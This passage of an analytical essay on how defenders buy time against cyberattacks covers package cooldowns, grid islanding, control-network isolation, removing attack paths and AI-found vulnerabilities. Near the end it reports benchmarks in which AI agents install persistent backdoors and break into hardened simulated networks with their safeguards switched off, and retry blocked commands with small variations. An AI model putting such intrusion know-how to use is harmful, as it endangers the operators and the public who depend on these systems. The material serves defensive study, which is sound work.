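The main objection to cooldowns is stronger when they are the default. Paterson argues in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that a cooldown works only because other people install the new version first, get hacked and raise the alarm. He thinks that even if this works for individuals, it cannot last as a rule for everyone, on practical or moral grounds. If nobody installs a version in its first three days, no victim can raise the alarm in that time.

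Supporters reply that security companies, not victims, find most malicious packages. These companies scan new versions as they appear, and they have an incentive to be first because a discovery is good advertising. One programmer makes this point in the discussion of quad's *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead*. If that is right, the scanners work just as well when nobody has installed the package. But the security company Datadog admits that its scanner and similar tools catch a malicious package only when they have rules for the signs its attacker leaves. A new technique might get past all of them until it does damage.

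The median of 3.1 hours is consistent with either explanation, since Santos-Grueiro measured how long malicious versions stayed online, not who found them. The new defaults should help settle the question. If malicious versions stay online longer as more tools wait, then early victims were finding many of them. Until then, the objection is a good reason not to depend on cooldowns alone, but it doesn't give any one company a good reason to go without them, because installing early would only add another victim.

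Paterson's own proposal would avoid the problem by having the registry hold every new version in an *upload queue* before releasing it to anyone. During the wait, scanners could examine it, volunteers could test it, and the registry could notify the package's authors, who would often immediately recognise a release they hadn't made. Debian, a version of Linux, already makes packages wait 2 to 10 days before they enter its testing edition. A queue also covers developers who install a package by hand outside the project's settings, which a cooldown in those settings does not. The registry would need staff to handle urgent exceptions, and Paterson suggests charging companies for faster review.

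The phased rollout in quad's title is a compromise that releases a new version to a growing share of users. It still exposes some people early, but it spreads that risk instead of leaving it with whoever forgot to set a cooldown.

### Urgent fixes and patient attackers

Waiting is dangerous when the new version repairs a flaw that attackers already know about. Savio, in *Dependency cooldown considered harmful*, argues that a rule to wait contradicts a rule to fix known flaws immediately whenever a fix is younger than the waiting period. This conflict will do more harm if AI helps attackers find and exploit flaws faster.

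GitHub's answer is to exempt security updates from Dependabot's wait. The exemption covers fixes for flaws that already have a public warning, but many fixes are first released as ordinary new versions. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) measured how long projects took to deal with security problems in packages they used from Maven, a Java registry. The median delay was 10.4 days for projects with ordinary version updates switched on and 73.2 days for those that appeared to use only Dependabot's security updates, largely because Dependabot waits for a public warning before proposing a security update.

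More diligent teams may be more likely to switch on ordinary updates, so the setting may not account for all of the difference. Still, adding three days to 10.4 leaves a much shorter delay than relying on security updates alone. It seems sensible to make ordinary updates often, after a short wait, and to exempt urgent fixes from that wait. A team that stopped updating for fear of malicious packages would be worse off.

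Cooldowns of a few days do little against attackers who are willing to wait. GitHub concedes this about dormant backdoors and sabotage by a package's own author. Tanaka and colleagues recount how the attacker who planted a backdoor in the compression software XZ Utils in 2024 first spent a long time winning its maintainer's trust. Cooldowns do force attackers in a hurry to write code that survives several days of inspection, which takes more skill and leaves more time for mistakes.

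Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* warns that developers learn to work around anything that slows them down. Sonatype has an interest in this argument because it sells tools for assessing whether packages are trustworthy. Early evidence is mildly against the warning, since none of the 135 projects that Tanaka and colleagues followed had abandoned the setting entirely by the end of the ten-month study. But these projects were volunteers, and a settings file doesn't show what developers install by hand.

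### Taking away the reward for being first

Stock exchanges use delays that are far too short to give anyone time to think. The US exchange IEX sends incoming orders through a coil of optical fibre that delays them by 350 microseconds. In that time the exchange's computers can update the prices of certain waiting orders, so a fast trader cannot profit from a price that is a fraction of a second out of date.

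The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a more thorough change in 2015. Most exchanges process orders one at a time as they arrive, so the first trader to react to news takes the whole profit. The economists compared the prices of E-mini futures with those of a fund that tracks the same 500 shares. The two should move together, so a gap between them offers a nearly riskless profit. Between 2005 and 2011 the median duration of these gaps fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit from each stayed about the same, so traders' spending on speed had only raised the speed needed to win.

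"The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race" recommends *frequent batch auctions*, in which the exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then matches them all at a single price. In a continuous market, a trader who can react 100 microseconds faster than the rest wins every race. In a batch auction, that advantage matters only when news arrives in the last 100 microseconds before the auction closes, which is one-thousandth of the interval. Otherwise, everyone's order arrives before the deadline and the best price wins.

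This mechanism helps against an attack only when the attacker is racing someone. It doesn't help against a worm, which isn't competing with its victims for a place in a queue, or against an intruder who can still get in a tenth of a second later. An attacker with a stolen password does race the account's owner when both can change the recovery address or request new privileges. If the system processes such requests once an hour and immediately notifies the owner at an older contact address, software that submits a request within a second gains nothing over a person who needs ten minutes. The owner has half an hour on average to object, provided the message arrives and the owner is awake to read it.

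## The case for disconnecting: islanded grids and isolated control systems

Defenders can also gain time by building a boundary in advance. Supporters argue that this limits the loss even when defenders detect the attack late, because the intruder has no connection to the systems on the other side.

Defenders often detect attacks on infrastructure very late. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) dates the likely first break-in at Ukraine's regional electricity companies to May 2014, 575 days before the intruders cut off about 225,000 customers. In Schwartau's formula, the detection time (D) was more than a year and a half, and no improvement in reaction time could have made up for that.

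An electricity company can disconnect two different things, its power lines or its data links.

| | Electrical islanding | Network isolation |
|---|---|---|
| What the operator disconnects | Power lines | Data links |
| What keeps working | Local generators and the customers they can supply | The control computers and the equipment they run |
| What it contains | An electrical disturbance | An intruder or malicious software |
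| What can still cross | Commands, if the control network spans both sides | Electrical disturbances |

Splitting a grid in two doesn't stop an intruder who can operate switches on both sides. Isolating the control network doesn't affect the flow of electricity, but staff may have to telephone a neighbouring company for readings that used to arrive automatically.

### Why grid protection has to be automatic

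Generators on an alternating-current grid turn in step, and their speed sets the grid's frequency, which is 50 Hz in Europe. When a power station fails, the remaining generators at first cover the shortfall with energy from their own rotation, so they slow down. Engineers measure this reserve as *inertia*, H, the stored energy divided by the generators' full output. An inertia of 5 seconds means the generators store as much energy as they would deliver in 5 seconds at full power.

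The stored energy is proportional to the square of the frequency, so a 1% drop in frequency releases about 2% of the energy. This is where the 2 comes from in the formula for how fast the frequency initially falls:

rate of fall = f0 × (lost share of power) / (2H)

Here f0 is the normal frequency. If a 50 Hz grid with an inertia of 5 seconds loses 10% of its power, the frequency falls at 50 × 0.1 / 10, or 0.5 Hz per second.

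| Share of power lost | Inertia (seconds) | Initial fall (Hz per second) | Time to reach 49 Hz (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 10% | 2 | 1.25 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 5 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 2 | 6.25 | 0.16 |

These times assume that nothing slows the fall. In practice, other generators increase their output and motors draw less power as they slow, but much of this response takes seconds. Wind and solar farms connect through electronics and normally add little inertia, so grids that rely on them have less time unless batteries or other fast reserves respond.

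Generators disconnect automatically at around 47.5 Hz to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse. To prevent this, grid companies use *load shedding*, in which relays cut off blocks of customers at preset frequencies. Suppose the relays in the first row's grid shed 5% of demand at 49 Hz and another 5% at 48.8 Hz. They cut off the first block after 2 seconds, which halves the rate at which the frequency falls. They cut off the second 0.8 seconds later, which restores the balance between supply and demand. No person could choose which customers to cut off in that time, so engineers make the choice years earlier.

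Load shedding worked in Great Britain on 9 August 2019, after a lightning strike and the loss of several generators. When the frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, relays disconnected about 1.1 million customers, and all had power again within about 45 minutes. The relays cut off whole districts regardless of who is in them, but each one measures the frequency at its own substation and needs no data link, so it still works when the network is isolated. However, badly set protective equipment can spread a failure.

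### Choosing where to split

An island survives only if its generators can roughly meet its demand from the moment it separates. South Australia's generators could not do this on 28 September 2016. Storms brought down transmission lines, several wind farms reduced their output, and the overloaded link to the neighbouring state of Victoria disconnected. South Australia became an island and lost about half its supply at once. Its frequency fell at about 6 Hz per second, close to the last row of the table. The load-shedding relays could not disconnect demand fast enough, and about 850,000 customers lost power.

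Choosing the boundary carefully reduces this danger. Suppose an operator splits a grid into a western part that generates 6 gigawatts and uses 5, and an eastern part that generates 4 and uses 5. The east is short of a fifth of the power it needs, and with an inertia of 4 seconds its frequency starts to fall at 1.25 Hz per second. If the operator moves the line east to put a city that uses 0.8 gigawatts in the western part, the east is short of only about 5%. Its frequency then falls at 0.3 Hz per second, and a single block of load shedding can correct the shortfall.

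The operator also has to keep generators that tend to speed up and slow down together in the same part of the grid, and leave each part enough equipment to control its voltage. The best boundary changes during the day with wind, sun and demand. An attacker who understands the grid could wait for an hour when the planned split would leave one side badly short of power, whereas natural faults strike at random.

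A *microgrid* is an island planned in advance, usually for a single site such as a hospital or a military base. It has its own generation and one main switch that separates it from the grid. Suppose a hospital normally uses 4 megawatts and has a 1.5-megawatt diesel generator. When the switch opens, the hospital must immediately drop everything except, say, 1.2 megawatts of essential equipment, or the generator will stall. At 1.2 megawatts the generator burns about 300 litres an hour, so a 20,000-litre tank lasts less than three days.

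### Restarting and rejoining

Most power stations need electricity to start, because their pumps, fans and controls run on it. After a complete blackout, the operator therefore needs a *black start*. A station that can start alone, such as a hydroelectric plant or a gas turbine with a diesel starter, sends power along a line to the next station, which then starts and supplies another. Operators reconnect customers in small blocks as they go. After hours without power, every heater and refrigerator in a district may switch on at once, so a block can draw far more power than usual and cause the partly restored grid to collapse again.

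Black start equipment sits idle for years and may fail when needed. In South Australia, neither of the two generators contracted to provide black start worked as planned, and the operator relied on power from Victoria. An attack that blacked out both states would have removed that option.

*Resynchronisation*, the rejoining of two islands, requires precise timing. Their voltages and frequencies must nearly match, and their waves must be in step. If one island runs at 50 Hz and the other at 49.9, they come into step once every 10 seconds and stay within 10 degrees of an exact match for only about half a second. Relays check the timing, because a badly timed connection can twist a generator's shaft. In the Aurora test of 2007, US government researchers wrecked a diesel generator by repeatedly connecting it out of step.

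Crews in DARPA's RADICS programme practised all this under attack. The programme's goal was to restore power within seven days of an attack too severe for utilities to handle alone. For a week in November 2018, utility staff and researchers worked on a small, purpose-built grid on Plum Island, off Long Island. In the scenario, the region had been without power for a month. The crews had to perform a black start and bring electricity to a critical site while a team playing the attackers interfered. The exercise is better evidence of what such a restart involves than of how long it would take, because few utilities would have dozens of cybersecurity researchers helping them in a national blackout.

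### Preparing a control network for isolation

Network isolation needs as much preparation as a black start. On 28 July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026), the FBI and international partners published *CI Fortify*, guidance on isolating the vital systems of power, water and other essential services. The agencies distinguish isolation from physical *separation*, in which the control network shares no active equipment with other networks. Separation has to come first, because if one switch carries both office and control traffic, nobody can disconnect the office network at that switch without affecting the plant.

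The preparation has six steps.

- Find the smallest set of systems that can deliver the service.
- Identify the customers who matter most, such as hospitals and military sites, and set a target for them in megawatts or litres of water a day.
- Group systems that are equally important and equally exposed to attack.
- Record every connection to the vital systems, with its owner, its purpose and how long the service can do without it. Suppliers' remote access, cloud services, mobile links and connections to other utilities all count.
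- Build the points at which staff can disconnect.
- Write a plan for isolation and test it.

Hidden dependencies are the main obstacle to disconnecting. A control room that appears self-sufficient may still rely on the office network to check logins, translate computer names into addresses or set its clocks. Others share storage, backups or the physical machines that run their virtual computers. If staff cut the connection without replacing these functions, the isolation can stop the service. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends testing all vital systems together, because a partial test can miss a dependency. Operators should also keep a paper copy of the isolation plan.

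The guidance includes a five-step example for an imaginary electricity transmission company. The agencies want each step to have a trigger set beforehand but let the operator choose it, so the triggers below are only illustrations.

| Step | What the company disconnects | Possible trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remote workers' access to control systems | A government warns of attacks on the industry |
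| 2 | Remote access from the company's own premises | A similar company reports an intrusion |
| 3 | All links between office and control networks | Staff find an intruder in the office network |
| 4 | Less important links to other control networks | A connected utility reports an intruder in its control network |
| 5 | Every remaining link to the vital systems | Staff find signs of tampering in the control network |

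Only the trigger for step 5 requires the company to detect anything in its control network. A warning about someone else can trigger the earlier steps, so a boundary can help against an intruder nobody has noticed. Acting on such weak evidence makes sense when disconnection is cheap. Suppose step 3 costs $50,000 a day in extra work for 20 days, or $1 million in total, and would prevent a $50 million loss if an attack came. The step is worth taking if the chance of an attack in that time is above 2%. Complete isolation costs much more, so it requires stronger evidence.

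Some operators cannot isolate their control systems completely. A water company with pumping stations across a large region, for example, may depend on a telephone company's lines. The agencies recommend treating those lines as hostile and encrypting the traffic with dedicated devices. Virtual networks divide traffic by software settings on shared equipment, and the agencies consider them only "minimally effective" and suitable as a temporary measure.

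CISA advises operators to prepare to run in isolation "for weeks to months" and to switch to manual work if isolation fails, Cybersecurity Dive reports. TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation* adds that operators should assume that telecommunications and suppliers will be unreliable and that attackers already have some access to control networks.

### Ukraine's crews close the breakers by hand

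The Ukrainian attacks show what happens when an intruder gets into the control network. At about 3:30 p.m. on 23 December 2015, operators at one regional electricity company saw the cursors on their screens move by themselves and open circuit breakers, the switches that connect power lines. Attackers struck a second company at about the same time and a third half an hour later. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the attackers opened breakers at more than 50 substations.

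*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), written by SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre (E-ISAC), describes how the attackers also tried to prolong the outage. They installed faulty software on the devices that passed commands to the substations, so operators could no longer close the breakers remotely. They erased workstations, scheduled a backup power supply to switch off, and flooded a call centre with thousands of calls.

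The companies took their control systems offline and sent engineers to the substations to close the breakers by hand. Power was back within six hours, but remote control took far longer to recover. Two months later the companies were still running the substations manually, and Lee and Conway report in *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack* that they lacked automation for almost a year. Lee and Conway, who helped investigate the attack, object to treating the six-hour recovery as a defensive success. They attribute its speed to staff who still knew how to run the grid manually. Lee heads Dragos, which sells security for industrial networks, but the long loss of automation supports their view.

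A year later the attackers had turned their manual work into software, known as CRASHOVERRIDE or Industroyer. According to Lee and Conway, work that had taken 20 people 45 minutes now took 45 seconds. Slowik (2018) reports that a substation of the national transmission company Ukrenergo lost power at 23:53 on 17 December 2016, and that the company switched to manual operation and began restoring supply within 30 minutes. The outage affected part of Kyiv for about an hour, according to university lecture notes (OT Security Notes, 2026).

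The attack ran 60 times faster, but recovery was still quick because crews again had to close open breakers and had only one substation to restore. If the same software had opened breakers at 50 substations, recovery time would again have depended on how many crews could drive to them.

Manual recovery can also help an attacker. Dragos found that the 2016 attackers tried to disable protective relays, which disconnect equipment before a fault damages it. The attempt failed, but Dragos concludes that the attackers intended the outage only as a first step. A crew that rushes to restore a line without working relays could expose expensive equipment to damage that takes months to repair. Staff therefore have to check the relays before they close the breakers, which adds time to each visit.

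Boundaries inside the control system could have reduced the 2015 outage. SANS and E-ISAC recommend limiting each workstation to one area, so that an intruder who takes over the workstation for the eastern breakers cannot open the western ones. They expect attackers to respond by sending commands straight to the equipment, which would then have to check that each command came from an authorised machine.

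### A way around the boundary in Poland

On 29 December 2025, during a cold spell, attackers tried to sabotage Polish energy sites. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by Poland's computer emergency team, CERT Polska, covers the attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms and a large plant that supplies heat to nearly 500,000 customers. An attack on a smaller heat and power plant, which serves about 50,000 residents, came to light later. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* reports that the wider attacks were formally attributed in July 2026 to Russia's security service, the FSB, but that CERT Polska did not attribute the attack on the smaller plant.

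| Attack | What stopped working | Customers who lost supply | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | More than 50 substations | About 225,000 | Six hours by hand; almost a year for automation |
| Ukraine, 2016 | One transmission substation | Part of Kyiv | Began within 30 minutes; outage lasted about an hour |
| Poland, wind and solar farms | Remote control at 30 or more sites | None | Generation continued throughout |
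| Poland, large heat plant | Security software blocked the data-wiping attack | None | No outage to recover from |
| Poland, smaller heat plant | A steam turbine and water treatment | None | Began after about 30 minutes |

At the wind and solar farms, the attackers destroyed the devices through which grid companies monitored and controlled the sites. The farms kept generating because they didn't need outside instructions. CERT Polska writes that the grid would have remained stable even if all of them had stopped. Whether isolation is practical therefore depends largely on whether equipment can run safely without its data link. If far more farms had lost their connection, the grid companies might have needed that remote control, because they also use it to reduce output when there is too much power.

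Automatic containment saved the large heat plant. The intruders had spent months in its network and held powerful administrator accounts. When they sent out software to wipe its computers, the plant's security software detected and blocked it.

The attack on the smaller plant went through a network that the industry regarded as closed. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the attackers' route from an internet-facing firewall at a wind farm. The farm used a mobile router to communicate with its grid company over a private cellular network. The grid company had required a simple serial cable for this traffic, partly to keep intruders out. The cable met the requirement, but someone had also connected the router's second socket to the farm's ordinary network. The attackers used that connection to enter the private network, where any device could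 contact any other. They found a controller at the heat plant that still had its factory password and used that controller to reach the plant's control systems.

A map of the plant's own connections would have listed the private cellular network, probably as a trusted link. Only a check of what else could use that network would have revealed the danger. CERT Polska found the same configuration at many Polish organisations and now advises operators to treat private networks they don't control the way they treat the internet.

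On the morning of the attack, the intruders were active in the plant from about 5:30 until 10:10. They stopped the turbine at around 7:00 and set new passwords on its controllers. Staff began the recovery at about 7:30 by resetting the controllers and loading backup copies of their programs. The backups prevented a longer outage, with no help from the boundary, and no customer lost heat or electricity. But because the staff thought a maintenance contractor had made a mistake, they were repairing equipment while the intruders could still reach it and could have stopped the turbine again.

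### Colonial Pipeline stops its own supply

Isolating a control system is meant to keep a service running, but an operator that doesn't trust the isolation may shut the service down. Colonial Pipeline, which runs from Texas to New Jersey, supplied about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Shortly before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on an office network computer. Staff began shutting down the pipeline at 5:55, and all 5,500 miles had stopped by 6:10.

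This response was quick, taking about an hour and a quarter from the note to a complete stop. But the shutdown caused most of the harm to the public. The pipeline didn't restart until the evening of 12 May, and thousands of petrol stations ran dry, partly because drivers rushed to fill their tanks. Investigators found no sign that the attackers had reached the control systems.

The company's chief executive, Joseph Blount, defended the decision as the way to keep the attack from spreading to those systems. This was reasonable given what staff knew that morning, since damage to the pipeline's controls could have caused a longer stoppage or an accident. But if staff had been sure where the links to the office network were, and that the pipeline could run without them, they might have needed only to cut those links. Press reports also suggested that the company was worried about billing, because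 the attack had disabled the systems that recorded what customers owed. A business system can be vital even if the physical equipment doesn't depend on it. *CI Fortify*'s advice to map connections and test complete isolation is meant to reduce uncertainty about where the links are and what can run without them.

Deliberate shutdowns are still right in some cases. Lee and Conway argue that a utility may reasonably switch off a power line when an intruder is manipulating its equipment, as US utilities do when a live line might start a wildfire. A short planned outage is better than a burnt-out transformer. The same reasoning favours shutting down a single line or generator if the operator, unlike Colonial, can tell which equipment is at risk.

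### The costs of running alone

Isolation reduces operators' exposure to attack but also cuts them off from information. Electricity companies continually exchange readings and schedules to keep supply and demand in balance. Without those links, each company has to rely on telephone calls and keep more generation in reserve, because it learns of its neighbours' problems later. Companies sharing a grid therefore need to agree beforehand on what they will still tell each other and how. One-way links, known as data diodes, can send readings out of a control network without letting commands in. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that badly installed diodes can disrupt operations, since some systems stop sending when they receive no acknowledgement.

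Security declines during a long isolation too. The control systems miss software updates, and outside specialists can no longer monitor them. Staff have to bring files in on memory sticks, which may carry malicious software, and the machines that scan the sticks may be out of date. An operator might therefore be safer for the first week but more exposed after the third month, particularly if the intruders have people who can reach the site.

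Manual operation needs many more workers. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or about four full-time employees before holidays and sickness. Keeping one person at each of 50 substations would therefore take more than 200 employees. Few utilities have that many spare staff who can operate a substation by hand, and automation gives new staff less practice at it. Ukraine's crews managed because they had kept the skill, so a utility that plans to fall back on manual operation has to pay for regular training.

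Disconnection is least reliable against an attacker who is already inside. It cuts off a person giving commands from elsewhere, or an AI agent whose model runs on an outside server, but it doesn't stop instructions the attacker left behind. In 2015 the attackers had scheduled a backup power supply to fail, and CRASHOVERRIDE could open breakers without anyone at a keyboard. An isolated network may also contain a forgotten connection, like the mobile controller at the Polish plant, so *CI Fortify* tells operators to keep testing whether anything can still cross the boundary.

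Before reconnecting an isolated network, staff have to rebuild the affected machines from copies that the intruder could not have altered, and find the route the intruder used. Rushing makes that route harder to find. The Polish plant's staff shortened the outage by resetting the controllers, but the reset erased the records of the attack, and investigators then needed more than three months to work out how the intruders had got in.

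## The case for removing attack paths so that speed matters less

An intruder who steals a password in seconds gains little if it gives access to nothing else. Supporters of removing attack paths therefore think defenders should close the routes from ordinary machines to valuable ones rather than try to outrun attackers. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. The first argument on the defenders' side is that they decide how the network is built.

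Hutchins makes the case most directly in his MalwareTech essay, arguing that the security operations centre should be the last line of defence but that many companies use it as a substitute for a well-built network. He doubts that AI-run security centres would keep up if criminals ever adopted capable AI attack tools on a large scale. An attacker only has to learn whether each step worked, while a defender has to find the intruder, avoid false alarms and keep services running.

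### Stealing a stored password

When someone logs on to a Windows computer remotely, the computer may keep a *hash* of the password in memory until the session ends, or sometimes until the next restart. A hash is a scrambled form of the password that many systems accept in its place, so a thief doesn't need to unscramble it. If a technician uses a domain administrator account to fix an employee's laptop, an intruder already on that laptop could steal the hash and use it to log on as the administrator. Hutchins's remedies block this attack at different steps.

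| Step in the attack | Measure that blocks it |
|---|---|
| A powerful account logs on to the laptop | Least privilege: technicians use accounts that can manage only laptops |
| The intruder copies the hash from memory | Credential Guard, a Windows feature, keeps it where the rest of the system can't read it |
| The intruder tries the laptop's own administrator password elsewhere | LAPS, a Microsoft tool, gives every machine a different one |
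| The intruder connects to another laptop | Segmentation: firewall rules stop laptops from contacting each other |
| The intruder goes on using the laptop and a stolen account | Automatic lockout: an alert isolates the laptop and locks the account |

An intruder can move to another machine only if the network allows the connection and the machine accepts a credential the intruder holds. If 1,000 laptops share one administrator password, an intruder who steals its hash from one laptop can log in to the other 999. LAPS prevents this by giving each laptop a different password. If staff forget to set up LAPS on 50 laptops, segmentation still keeps the intruder from reaching them.

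Automatic lockout suits this attack because employees almost never copy passwords out of memory by accident. Hutchins would have the software cut the laptop off from both the internet and the company network. Lockout alone might still be too slow to stop the fastest intruders. With Credential Guard switched on, the attempt raises the same alarm but gives the intruder nothing useful, so the lockout no longer has to be faster than the intruder.

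Locking the account matters as much as isolating the machine. If staff wipe the machine but leave the stolen credentials working, the intruder can return from somewhere else. Companies often don't lock the account because an employee or an important service is using it. Hutchins wants companies to be able to replace any credential on command. He also recommends exercises that give testers a workstation and an employee's password, to check whether the company's network and automatic rules stop them without help from the security operations centre.

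He argues from experience and gives no figures for how many intrusions these measures prevent. Capita's case supports his argument, because the company had not tiered its administrator accounts.

### Putting the worst outcome out of reach

Engineers can apply the same idea to physical equipment by making sure that no command can cause the worst damage. This is part of *cyber-informed engineering*, which designs against digital attack from the start, as engineers already do for fire or metal fatigue. Idaho National Laboratory developed a version called consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering, which assumes that a skilled and determined attacker will get into the network. It has four phases, which a chemical plant could apply to a compressor that fills a gas tank. Suppose the tank normally holds gas at 6 bar and may burst above 12, and the compressor can raise the pressure by 1 bar a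 minute.

- *Consequence prioritisation.* The team lists events that would do unacceptable harm, drops those that nobody could cause digitally, and scores the rest. Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel (2020), in *CCE Phase 1*, suggest criteria such as safety, cost and the length of the outage, typically with scores of 0, 1, 3 or 5. The team assumes that the attacker already has every password and understands the plant. A burst tank scores 5 for safety, so it goes to the top of the list.
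- *System-of-systems analysis.* The team maps everything the tank depends on and looks for "unverified trust". Here the controller believes whatever the pressure sensor reports, and a contractor's laptop can change the controller's program.
- *Consequence-based targeting.* The team plans the attack as an attacker would. The attacker reprograms the controller to run the compressor continuously while the operators' screen shows 6 bar. This requires the tank's drawings and a copy of the program, so the plant can watch for anyone collecting them.
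- *Mitigations and protections.* A *protection* makes the event impossible by digital means. A *mitigation* makes the attack harder, easier to notice or cheaper to recover from.

*CCE Phase 4* (Miller and Freeman, 2020) gives an example of a protection, a float switch that cuts the power to a pump when a tank is too full. The gas tank's equivalent is a spring-loaded relief valve that opens at 9 bar. Without the valve, staff have six minutes to notice a rise in pressure that their screens don't show. The valve keeps the pressure safe however long they take, provided it can release gas as fast as the compressor supplies it. The attacker can still waste gas and stop production, but can't change the spring's tension with a command, whereas the attackers in Ukraine in 2016 could at least try to disable digital relays over the network.

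Mitigations can be worthwhile too. Miller and Freeman report that one Ukrainian power company found intruders in its office network months before the 2015 blackouts. The company failed to remove them completely, but the intruders didn't attack it that December, perhaps because it had become too much trouble to attack.

Mechanical protection works only against commands that push equipment outside its safe range. It can't stop an attacker from opening a circuit breaker, because engineers use the same command in normal operation. It also can't prevent data theft.

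### Old equipment and reluctant managers

A relief valve costs little compared with rebuilding the controls of 200 substations. The laboratory's method leaves each company to decide how much money, time and staff it can commit. Miller and Freeman warn that any design change can introduce new risks, so engineers have to review the protections as well.

In *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*, Micah Steffenson, a manager at the laboratory, argues that the economics of redesign are improving because monitoring and incident response cost more every year, while a redesign is a one-time investment. If a redesign cost $2 million plus $100,000 a year in upkeep and saved $500,000 a year in monitoring, it would pay for itself in five years even without an attack. However, Steffenson gives no real figures, and a company that redesigns its equipment still has to monitor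 it.

The main obstacle may be incentives. Steffenson points out that energy, water and health companies profit in the short term from connecting everything, while the value of resilience is hard to measure before an emergency. Hutchins hears similar objections in offices, where executives regard hardening as slow, expensive and disruptive. They are sometimes right about the disruption. Credential Guard, for example, blocks some old ways of logging in, and a hospital scanner that runs an outdated version of Windows may not support it. The hospital can then put the scanner on its own network segment and allow only the connections it needs.

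### Giving defenders the first look

Attack paths also run through software flaws that nobody has found yet. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 partners, including makers of widely used software, access to its Mythos Preview model so they could fix such flaws before attackers had equally capable models. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model.

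Anthropic also searched open-source software itself. Anthropic (2026) gives the following totals for all its models up to 2 November.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

Only about one in eight reported flaws had a patch. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports 421 patched flaws in early September, so maintainers fixed 208 more over roughly the next eight weeks. At that pace, patching the remaining 4,458 reported flaws would take more than three years. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) points out that Anthropic's separate public ledger marks only 217 as fixed.

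Companies patched their own code much faster. Customers of another Anthropic tool, using a weaker model, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to the fact that volunteers maintain much open-source software, and some of them asked it to send reports more slowly. Advance access therefore helps most when the recipient has paid staff and controls the code.

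The backlog may be less dangerous than it looks. Among flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and maintainers only 51.3%, according to Garrity. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe security flaws. VulnCheck, which sells help in deciding which flaws to fix first, found that attackers had used only 2 of 442 flaws credited to Anthropic. The search may still have been useful, since early repair is supposed to keep flaws from being used.

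The lead may already be over. If downloadable models are seven months behind the best models at finding flaws, as they are on AISI's simulated networks, the lead that began in April ended around November, with most of the reported flaws still unfixed.

### How long to keep a flaw secret

A *disclosure window* is the time a maintainer has to fix a flaw before its finder makes it public, usually 90 days. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets shorter windows for flaws the company reports from 1 January 2027.

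| Type of flaw | Days until publication | Possible extension (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Critical or high severity | 30 | 14 |
| Other | 45 | 14 |
| Attackers already use it | 7 | 7 |

A shorter disclosure deadline makes sense if attackers are likely to use AI to find the same flaw within weeks, because users then need the warning sooner. But if the maintainer misses the deadline, attackers learn of the flaw before a repair exists. In May, Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. By then, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported. The average presumably leaves out the rest, so the true average is probably longer. Even at two weeks each, a lone maintainer who receives five reports at once and handles them in turn will finish only two within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many reports.

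Users then have to install the patch. Anthropic will generally wait another 30 days before publishing full technical details, but a skilled attacker can often find the flaw sooner by comparing the old and new versions of the program. Many users will also take longer than 30 days to update, as projects in the Maven study typically did when they relied on security updates alone.

### Hardening against AI attackers

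*CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest measurement of hardening because it ran the same tasks with and without defences. It gave AI agents limited access to a compromised machine and asked them to install a way back in that would survive events such as a restart. The defences were ordinary controls, such as refusing to run programs without a valid signature. Each agent had three attempts at each of 128 tasks.

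| Model | Success without defences | Success with defences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.6% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 40.6% | 10.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 34.4% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33.6% | 8.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 18.8% | 5.5% |

The defences prevented between two-thirds and three-quarters of the successes, a large effect that an attacker with many targets could still overcome. If an agent has an independent 13.3% chance of success on each of 20 machines, it will succeed on at least one 94% of the time. Hardening therefore works better together with automatic lockout. The agents often mistook a refusal for an ordinary error and repeated the blocked command with small changes, giving defensive software many chances to detect them. If the first refusal locks the account, the agent can't try the other 19 machines.

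Newer models are much better at attacking hardened networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security controls than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted route to a takeover. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had come close to completing the easier network, never solved this one. The two newer OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, using routes that the designers hadn't intended. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so criminals using the public versions would find this harder. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which AISI consulted on its harder networks, responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

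The result is a serious problem for Hutchins's position, which he supported with an older model's failures on an easier network. The controls that stopped one model did not stop its successors, because defenders can close only the routes they know about and the newer models found others.

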